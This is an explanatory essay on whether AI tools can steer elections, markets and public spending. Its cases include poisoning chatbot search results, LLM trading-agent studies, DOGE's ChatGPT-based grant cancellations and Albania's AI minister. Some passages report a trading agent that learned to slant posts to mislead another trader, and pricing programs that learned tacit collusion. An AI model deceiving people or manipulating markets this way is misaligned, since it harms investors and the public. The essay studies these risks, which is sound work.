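As more voters ask chatbots about elections, campaigns have more reason to influence the answers. A chatbot's owner can do this by editing its instructions, as the Grok episode suggests. An outsider has to influence the text the chatbot reads. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a campaign can publish pages that closely match the questions voters are likely to ask. This should work best for obscure candidates, since a few new pages may be most of what a search about them finds.

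Two tests have measured how often chatbots repeat false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found false claims in only about 5% of answers, mainly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered. Neither test covered candidates, but the second is consistent with the idea that obscure elections are the most vulnerable.

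Some operations that AI companies exposed in 2026 had built material that could serve this purpose. The French agency designed its articles to rise in search rankings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, a list of famous supposed experts, and a library of stolen research. In a sample of 36 of its articles, 34 were copies. Its social media posts had few viewers, but a chatbot searching for a source on sovereignty might still use its site.

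### Operations that nobody finds

A case report can prove that somebody is using a method, but not how many decisions the method has changed. The cases that become public also aren't a fair sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. It catches many operations while they are still being built, which partly explains their small audiences, and it can't observe an operation once it goes live.

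Other operations do not use an American company's model. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. A couple of weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI then searched for the posts and found almost no engagement, with four views for the most popular video. OpenAI also learned of a much larger effort, but only because the user described it when asking for help with writing. The user said it involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers.

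The lack of known successes is more reassuring about elections than about officials. An operation generally has to reach many people to change a national election, and journalists, platforms and rival parties watch for such operations. A few hundred well-written letters to a county commission might attract no attention. The fakes in North Carolina came to light because two commissioners happened to write back.

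Agencies could measure how common the method is by checking who wrote a random sample of comments on every rule and publishing the results. To learn how often it changes a decision, they would need a comparison, for example between boards that see a count of all comments and boards that see only a count of comments whose authors were confirmed.

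## Can trading and investment systems steer markets?

Officials respond to markets. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, which raised the government's borrowing costs. Within a month the government had reversed most of the cuts and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had announced her resignation. A trading system that could cause such a sell-off at will would have strong influence over a government.

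Steering finance can mean making profits, moving prices or deciding what capital is used for, and a system may do one of these without the others. Profits affect politics only when someone spends them on it. Prices matter when they stay high or low for long enough to change what a government or company pays to borrow. Control over capital is the most direct power, because a system that decides where money goes doesn't have to beat the market. Software can have this control by managing an investment fund, choosing grant recipients or casting shareholder votes.

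### Two sudden falls

Very simple programs can already move prices. On 6 May 2010 an American fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, set out to protect its shares against a fall in the market by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that prices were already falling and buyers were scarce. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

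This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Trading volume rose, so the company's program sold faster, even though there were no more buyers who would keep the contracts than before. According to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of this size would normally take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 990 points, to 9.1% below its opening level.

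As the contract's price collapsed, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Its price then began to recover, though many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes. Most prices were back to sensible levels about half an hour after the sale began. The Dow closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), so it regained about two thirds of the fall.

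The second incident began at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press account on Twitter to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 0.9%. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. Associated Press (2013) reported that the price of oil and the yield on US government bonds also dipped. The agency announced the hack at 1:12 p.m., and share prices recovered within minutes.

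Programs that scan headlines probably did some of the selling, since prices fell faster than most people could have checked the story. Nobody seems to have measured how much. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so a program with slightly stricter checks might have waited.

Both falls reversed because nothing had happened to make American companies worth less, so investors who realised this could profit by buying. The fall in British bonds lasted longer because investors believed the tax cuts had made the bonds worth less. To keep a price down long enough to worry a finance minister, a system would have to go on selling or change what other investors believe.

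### What it costs to push a price

Large orders usually move prices by a fairly predictable amount, known as the square-root law:

I = c × σ × √(Q/V)

Here I is the price change the order causes, σ is the share's usual daily price movement, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's total trading, and c is a constant. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and put c between 0.63 and 0.77. The data were anonymous, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo data that identify the trader. It argues that the effect is largely mechanical, meaning that an order moves the price whether or not the trader knows anything. If so, an AI can't avoid this cost through intelligence alone.

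For a share that usually moves 2% a day, with $10 billion of daily trading and c at 0.7, an order for $100 million (1% of the day's trading) moves the price by 0.7 × 2% × √0.01, or 0.14%. Moving the price by 1% takes about $5.1 billion, and by 2% about $20 billion, if the law still holds for orders that large. The trader then owns shares bought at inflated prices, and selling them pushes the price back down.

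Moving the market by one point took much less money in the flash crash because few buyers were present and other programs made the fall worse. A system that could predict such moments might move prices a long way with little money, but the same conditions attract bargain hunters afterwards.

### Whether AI agents beat the market

A skilled trading system might make enough money to buy influence in other ways. Purpose-built programs have done this for a few owners. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades by computer, made a fortune for Robert Mercer, who became one of Donald Trump's largest donors in 2016. The programs had no part in Mercer's choice of candidate.

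Researchers know more about agents that run on language models, because they can test those themselves. They usually begin with a backtest, which runs a strategy on past data. Backtests can easily make an AI look better than it is. The model may have read about the period during training, and researchers often leave out trading costs or choose companies they already know did well. FinMem, an early agent, reportedly gained 23% trading Microsoft shares. Over a slightly different period, with trading costs included, it lost 22%, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

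*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024, including companies that later disappeared from the market. On randomly chosen large companies, buying and holding the shares returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. The agents were too cautious when the market rose and too bold when it fell. They ran on models of the GPT-4o generation, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

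Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six newer models on three periods, showing them each headline only after its publication. This precaution matters because a simple rule that bought shares on good company news and bet against them on bad news gained 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it could act only after the headline came out.

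The table shows total returns when Wang hid the names of the companies and the dates.

| | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, range of model averages | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

The agents did better than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept about half their money in cash. To separate such choices from skill at picking shares, Wang calculated each agent's alpha, the return left after subtracting what anyone could have earned by holding the market and a few common types of share. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the 2020 crash, the agents cut their shareholdings from 69% of their money at the peak to 14% at the bottom,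 then bought back too late.

Agents have done badly with real money too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that people funded and an AI traded for 21 days. The typical account lost about half its value, and only 16.2% made a profit. This was a harsh test, because the agents traded memecoins, which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. But the company that ran the agents published the results, and it had no obvious reason to make the agents look bad.

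*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Every trading day from April 2025, Chen and Pu had a leading model search the web and score about 1,000 large American companies. The 20 stocks it scored highest would have gained about 50% in nine months, compared with 26% for the index. Chen and Pu collected each score before the market opened, so the scores couldn't reflect later events.

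That result is promising but not yet strong. An advantage that large would arise by chance about once in 70 tries, and more often if researchers test several versions of a strategy. The model showed no skill at spotting bad shares, and its advantage shrank quickly beyond the top 20. The portfolio was also hypothetical. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents could make money in live markets, but none won consistently across different assets.

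The two 2026 stock-market studies may disagree because Chen and Pu's model could search the web, whereas Wang's agents saw only prices and a few headlines. Wang also used small and mid-sized models, and the most capable ones might do better. Testing that would take several years of live trading.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs might also make money without outsmarting the market, by learning not to compete with one another, which economists call algorithmic collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible action in each situation and updates it using the resulting profit. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to charge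 more than competing firms would.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at the high price and $5 a day at the low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns $15 that day, but the rival then matches the low price for two days. Over the three days, the seller that cut its price earns $15 + $5 + $5 = $25, instead of the $30 it would have earned by keeping its price high. After trying this a few times, a program gives price cuts a lower score. The punishment works only if the program gives enough weight to future profit. In this example, it must value a dollar tomorrow at more than about 62 cents today.

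*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result among simulated traders. Each trader is a program with private information about what an asset is worth. If one program buys heavily, the price rises and reveals its information, so all the programs earn more if they all trade in smaller amounts. But each would still gain by trading more than its rivals.

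Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs learned to trade with restraint. In calm markets, an unusually large price move suggested that a rival was trading aggressively, and the programs responded by trading aggressively themselves. In other markets, the restraint came from a flaw in how they learned. A program that tried aggressive trading and lost money through bad luck might never try it again, and so never discover that it was profitable on average. If every program made this mistake, they would all trade less aggressively without any threat of punishment.

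Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters in law because competition rules mostly target agreements, but it matters less to other investors, who lose the same money either way.

Such learning is harder in real markets. A simulated program can face the same few rivals for a great many rounds, while real traders come and go, change their methods and react to news. A newcomer can also profit by refusing to collude. Language models may need less practice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which pricing agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, though these were also simulations. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues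 called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess.

Even if trading programs colluded successfully, their owners would gain profits rather than control. Collusion might also make prices less informative, because when programs trade less aggressively, prices reflect less of their information.

### Why profits stop growing

Chen and Pu's result, adjusted for market movements, implies a return of roughly 46% a year. At that rate, a system that started with $1 billion would have about $44 billion after ten years. Such growth is very unlikely to last, partly because large orders are expensive to execute.

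Suppose the system correctly predicts that the share in the earlier example will rise by 0.3%. Its buying pushes the price up, and under the square-root law the average price it pays includes two thirds of that increase. It earns the most, about $460,000, by buying roughly $460 million of shares. If it buys $1 billion, it makes almost nothing. A fund with ten times as much money therefore can't earn ten times as much from the same idea and has to find others. Renaissance kept its best-known fund small and gave outside investors their money back, even though the fund had earned extraordinary returns.

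Competition shrinks the advantage further, because if everyone can rent the same model, prices soon reflect its insights. Ren and colleagues describe research in which a language model used headlines to predict the next day's share prices, but did less well as more people used language models.

Other people can also stop a system that becomes too successful or disruptive. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, brokers can close an account, and courts can freeze money. European rules require investment firms to test trading programs before using them and to monitor them in real time. But American guidance issued in April 2026 on how banks should manage the risks of their models leaves out AI agents, according to Ren and colleagues.

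### Rumours aimed at traders and banks

Persuading other investors may be a cheaper way to move a price than trading. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a trading program that could also post on a simulated social network. At each step the program chose how much to buy or sell and how positive or negative its next post should be, and a small language model wrote the post. Its only objective was to increase the value of its holdings. It learned to slant its posts to influence another trader, and Ren and colleagues report that this raised its profit by about 50%.

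This is persuasion by a very narrow system that nobody had told to mislead anyone. But the system misled a program designed to trade on the mood of posts. Human investors would be more varied and might learn to ignore the account. AI traders may be easier to mislead. In another test that Ren and colleagues describe, 26.7% of fake news items changed an AI agent's trade.

Rumours about banks could do more lasting damage. A share that falls on a false rumour becomes a bargain, but withdrawals weaken a bank even when the rumour behind them is false, which gives other customers a reason to leave. In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours (Cyprus Mail, *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows*, 2025). But that bank had real losses, and most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit.

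In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of whether AI-written rumours could start a bank run. They showed 500 people in the UK false AI-generated stories about banks and asked whether those people would move their money. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to and 27.2% somewhat likely. The researchers projected that showing an advertisement 1,000 times would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money, a total of £3.3 million at an average balance of £8,267. They also estimated that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million.

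These figures are almost certainly far too high. Saying you would move your money is much easier than moving it, which means opening another account and perhaps redirecting your salary and bills. Survey participants also pay closer attention than people scrolling past an advertisement. Many customers would check the story or remember that insurance then covered deposits up to £85,000, about ten times the average balance. If one viewer in 2,000 acted, the rate Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed for a political video, 1,000 showings would move about £4,000.

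Even that might be a good return on a few pounds of advertising, but a bank run would start only if many people acted at about the same time. A better test would measure whether customers contact their bank after seeing a harmless rumour, though it would be hard to run ethically. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the danger as a hazard because no such run had occurred.

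### When many investors use the same model

A fall in prices might also spread because many AI agents react in the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. If the firms all sold at once, fewer buyers would be left to stop the fall. Something similar happened in 2022, when pension funds with like strategies had to sell British bonds at the same time and the Bank of England stepped in to buy.

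The evidence on whether AI agents trade alike is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language models copied other traders less than people did and relied more on their own information. But agents can make the same trade without copying each other, because those running the same model tend to reach the same conclusion from the same information. In Barton and colleagues' trial, where every account used the same model, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour. The agents had only 12 cryptocurrencies to choose from, and the trial didn't compare them with human traders, who also chase fashionable investments.

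A company that supplied such agents to millions of savers could influence where their money went even if the agents were poor traders. Wang found that adding a rule to hold more cash when markets looked uncertain cut the share of one model's portfolio held in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points. If agents following that rule managed $500 billion, about $150 billion would leave the stock market. The company could also instruct the agents to avoid a particular government's bonds. Customers might object if they noticed, and laws usually require investment managers to act in their clients' interests.

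A change in what the agents see might be harder to notice. Barton and colleagues also studied a second platform, where agents traded mostly with simulated money and saw a list of the three assets whose prices had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two were otherwise much alike. The operator could have directed money towards particular assets by changing the list, without altering any customer's instructions.

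## Software that decides who gets funded

A system can direct money without trading well if the people who control a budget follow its advice. In the simplest arrangement, an official chooses a criterion, such as whether a grant relates to an unwelcome subject. Software applies it to thousands of cases and produces a list, which staff approve after checking little of it.

Whoever words the criterion gains power over every case at once, including cases that experts used to judge one by one. If the wording is vague, the software applies an interpretation that nobody chose. The resulting list then makes cancellation the default, so somebody has to make a case for keeping a contract rather than for cancelling it.

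Carefully checking the software's output would remove much of the reason for using it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 76,000 contracts, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*. One person spending ten minutes on each contract would need more than six years of full-time work to read them all. An official with a month to finish can either hire about 75 readers or rely on the software's output.

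### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and archives. Scholars and their associations sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

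Awarding a grant normally takes several rounds of human judgement. Outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. Cancelling a grant was very rare. An official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could remember only a couple of cases, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

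In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit in the president's office, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

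Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and include an explanation of under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

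Asking whether a grant relates "at all" to diversity was likely to produce mistakes, because almost anything about people does. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. It also flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and ventilation system (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*).

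The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for few grants. On the day he first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with money the government could presumably take back. DOGE eventually put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97%. McMahon found that a DEI label was enough to get a grant cancelled, but many grants without the label lost their funding too. ChatGPT mostly contributed reasons for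 cancelling grants. At five minutes each, a person would have needed almost 100 hours to write explanations for the roughly 1,160 entries in Fox's spreadsheet.

In court, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. PBS News reports that McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". In May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

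The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeals court is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection (Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate case over grants that two agencies had tried to take from University of California researchers (CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*).

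### The veterans' contracts

Software may have had more influence over contracts at the VA, which provides health care to former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience in health care or government, finished the first version of a program for reviewing contracts on his second day, with an AI's help. The program used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

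According to the news organisation ProPublica, Lavingia told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". Applying that rule takes knowledge of how a hospital works, which neither he nor the model had. The model marked a contract for internet service, for example. Lavingia had foreseen some problems of this kind. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* shows that his instructions protected systems for electronic medical records. But nobody writing a rule for 76,000 contracts can list every exception in advance.

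The program also read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about four pages, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. It estimated that more than a thousand contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's article as Truthout republished it. An error like that could determine which contracts get attention, because someone looking for savings would naturally start with the largest. It isn't known whether anybody used the figures this way.

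It is also unclear who made the final decisions. Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The department's press secretary said employees reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it. But many people inside the VA said they couldn't see who decided. These accounts could all be true, because several people can review a contract without any of them having the power to stop its cancellation.

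The VA cancelled hundreds of contracts, a tiny share of its 76,000. That total doesn't measure the program's effect, since the department was reviewing all of its contracts and might have cancelled many of the same ones anyway. But a program that decides which contracts officials look at could matter a great deal when they cancel one in a hundred, whereas it hardly matters when they cancel nearly everything, as they did at the NEH.

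Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans, ProPublica reports. No court seems to have ruled on these contracts.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania promised to give software far more authority than either American agency did. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, to oversee public procurement (EUISS (2025)). Its main job would be to manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025).

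A week later, Diella's avatar told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). That description was closer to what followed, as the government hasn't deployed Diella to make decisions by itself, according to DESIblitz. DW notes that other people may write what the avatar says, and reports that the actor who lent it her face and voice has gone to court over the use of both.

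*AI in public Procurement*, an Albanian policy paper from May 2026 (Brojka, 2026), still described Diella's procurement role in terms of what Rama had said it would do. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have documented any contract that Diella awarded. The government's plan to digitize every stage of procurement runs until 2030, according to *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency*, a page by Samsearch, which sells procurement software.

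Even a fully working Diella might not end favouritism. Rama often points out that it has no cousins to favour, but the officials who write the tenders do. If a ministry wants a particular firm to build a bridge, it can require bidders to have built three bridges of the same length in the past five years, knowing that only that firm has. Software that applies the criteria correctly will then select the favoured firm. The result may be harder to challenge because an impartial machine appears to have made the choice.

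Another Albanian government plan, to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026, may matter more for policy. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would summarise sessions members had missed and suggest responses during debates. Whoever wrote their instructions could influence what dozens of legislators heard and said, without awarding any contracts.

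### How JPMorgan votes its clients' shares

Fund managers vote at company meetings on behalf of the shareholders whose money they manage. These proxy votes help decide who sits on a company's board, what its executives earn and sometimes how it reports on climate change or political donations. Many managers buy voting advice from ISS and Glass Lewis, which together have over 90% of that market (Banking Dive).

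In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management stopped using both firms for its American votes and replaced them with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan was the first major asset manager to do so. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to an internal memo quoted by The Daily Upside.

Fortune puts the client assets involved at more than $7 trillion, while the law firm Paul, Weiss gives about $4 trillion. The larger figure may include JPMorgan's separate business managing money for wealthy families, since the memo came from the division that covers both businesses. Both figures presumably include bonds, cash and foreign companies, so neither is the value of the shares that Proxy IQ helps to vote.

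People at JPMorgan can overrule the system. It sends recommendations to portfolio managers, and the company has kept its own team of voting specialists, according to Private Banker International. Paul, Weiss makes the stronger claim that JPMorgan is relying on AI tools to make voting decisions, but Private Banker International's account draws on the memo itself. JPMorgan doesn't appear to have published how often its managers reject a recommendation. Many American companies hold their shareholder meetings in the same few weeks of spring, so a busy manager may well accept most recommendations.

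A small change in the recommendations could settle a close vote. Suppose a manager holds 3% of a company's voting shares and plans to vote for a proposal that is about to pass by 51% to 49%. If the software recommends voting against and the manager follows it, the proposal fails by 48% to 52%. Across 3,000 meetings, a slight change in how the software treats one kind of proposal might alter many results, though most votes aren't that close.

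But two companies were already advising much of the industry on the decisions that Proxy IQ took over, so these weren't independent human judgements at each fund, and an error or bias at either company could affect many managers at once. Power over these votes would become more spread out if every large manager built its own system, and more concentrated if they all rented the same one.

### A chatbot that attracted money

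Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X and is owned by Andy Ayrey, had no official role. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen became interested in its posts and, after some negotiation with it, sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024).

The chatbot had been posting about a "singularity" based on goatse, an old and obscene internet joke. On 10 October somebody launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT on the same theme, and the chatbot endorsed it (Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*). GOAT's market value started at $5,000 (The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches*) and passed $800 million in less than two weeks (Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*), and its eventual peak may have been higher.

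The $800 million is the coin's market value, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not the amount people invested. If a billion coins exist and somebody buys a thousand of them for 80 cents each, the market value is $800 million even though only $800 has changed hands. The chatbot received nearly two million coins as a gift. With about a billion in existence, those were worth roughly $1.6 million on paper, but selling them all at once would have pushed the price down.

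People were mostly responsible for the coin's rise. DL News reports that Ayrey said somebody else created the coin and tagged the chatbot, but some buyers had apparently misread a popular post and thought the AI had made it. Ayrey has also admitted that the chatbot often relies on human discretion. Andreessen talked about the coin on a podcast, which may have raised the price further, according to The Defiant. After that, speculators bought because they expected others to buy.

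Truth Terminal is also a lucky exception. Millions of such coins exist and nearly all fail, so one success is weak evidence of how well a chatbot can raise money. But it shows that a fairly crude system can attract a fortune if people enjoy the story.

### Borrowed authority

The American cases suggest that software can be wrong often and still have influence if the people in charge want a list quickly, whereas Sotala's imagined AI adviser gained its influence by never being wrong. These cases are good evidence that software can help redirect public money without general intelligence. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, but Fox used it for a task that hardly needs one. Before he turned to it, he had searched the grants for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay".

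The same fact weakens the case that AI caused the cancellations. DOGE could have cancelled nearly the same grants with a word search and enough determination. Its power came from control over the NEH's money, which ChatGPT did not help it obtain. But AI makes such power easier to use, because two people can now do work that once required the cooperation of many staff, some of whom might have objected.

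People can take back the authority they give to software, and none of the systems described here could have stopped them. An agency head can discard a list the software produced, and a portfolio manager can vote against its recommendation.

Undoing the effects is slower. McMahon's final ruling came 13 months after the cancellations, and by then some scholars' planned research periods had ended. The NEH had required one of them, Elizabeth Kadetsky, to take a year's leave from her university for a $60,000 grant. DOGE cancelled the grant before it began.

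The ruling also depended on evidence the government hadn't volunteered. Its first submission contained 27 documents, with nothing about ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, and some of those revealed how Fox had used ChatGPT. People who never receive a grant would have much more trouble finding out that software had ranked them last, and might never think to sue.

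Delegating decisions to software may become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. An agency that lets software review its grants may dismiss the staff who used to review them and lose their knowledge. JPMorgan could go back to ISS and Glass Lewis next year, but only if enough other clients keep those firms in business.

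## How far money moves elections and policy

A trading program with a fortune, or software that controls a budget, can change who governs only if political spending can. The evidence concerns money directed by people, but it gives a rough limit for an AI with the same budget, because the AI would have to buy the same advertisements, meetings and lobbyists. It could outdo people only by making better choices about what to buy.

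### What donors get from Congress

Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell whether their money changes anything. A legislator who meets a donor might have agreed to the meeting without the donation. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running a field experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted Congress to ban a chemical.

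In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, asking each to meet with about a dozen local people who supported the ban. All of these people had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO described them as donors in only 64 of the emails, chosen at random, and as constituents in the other 127.

Of the 64 offices that knew they were dealing with donors, 12 (18.8%) offered a meeting with the representative or a senior staff member, compared with 7 of the other 127 (5.5%). Eight offices in the first group (12.5%) and three in the second (2.4%) offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance, though their exact size is uncertain because there were so few meetings. The two groups were about equally likely to grant a meeting of some kind, so the word "donor" affected only who came to it.

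Being known as donors therefore got people's arguments in front of somebody who could act on them, which is the exposure step in the chain from speech to policy. The experiment doesn't show that the arguments worked. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. But the emails didn't suggest that anyone had donated to the representative being contacted. Someone who had given that representative a large donation could probably expect more.

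### Whether companies gain when their candidates win

If donations buy favours, a company's value should rise when a candidate it funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this in a 2020 study, summarised in their research brief for the Cato Institute, using data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. They focused on races so close that luck largely decided the winner.

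Share prices moved almost identically whether the candidate a company backed had barely won or barely lost. A second test, which used betting odds to track changes in Senate candidates' chances, gave nearly the same result. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value from having one additional friendly official in office.

For a company worth $50 billion, that 0.3% ceiling is $150 million, while its political committee can give a candidate at most $10,000 for a primary and a general election together. The study therefore rules out large average effects on a company's value, but not a huge return on a small donation. It also could not detect favours that a company would have received from either candidate.

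Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2013), an earlier draft paper, found by contrast that companies that had backed the winner of a close special election gained 1.7% to 6.8% of their share value relative to companies that had backed the loser. Special elections fill vacant seats between regular elections, so other news is less likely to distort the comparison, but they are rare. The later study deserves more weight because it had far more data and found no effect, even in Senate races alone or governor's races alone.

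Neither study covers lobbying, in which companies pay people to put their case to officials. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018) found in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* that legal limits on donations push a good deal of corporate money into lobbying and other political spending. Since a lobbyist can approach whoever wins, comparing narrow winners with narrow losers would miss most of what lobbying achieves. Companies' political spending as a whole might therefore have a large effect on policy even if their donations have little.

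### Two industries in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) estimates that super PACs representing the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the November 2026 congressional elections, including about $170 million of crypto money. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI share at $79 million, spread over 68 seats.

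Most of the AI money came from two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

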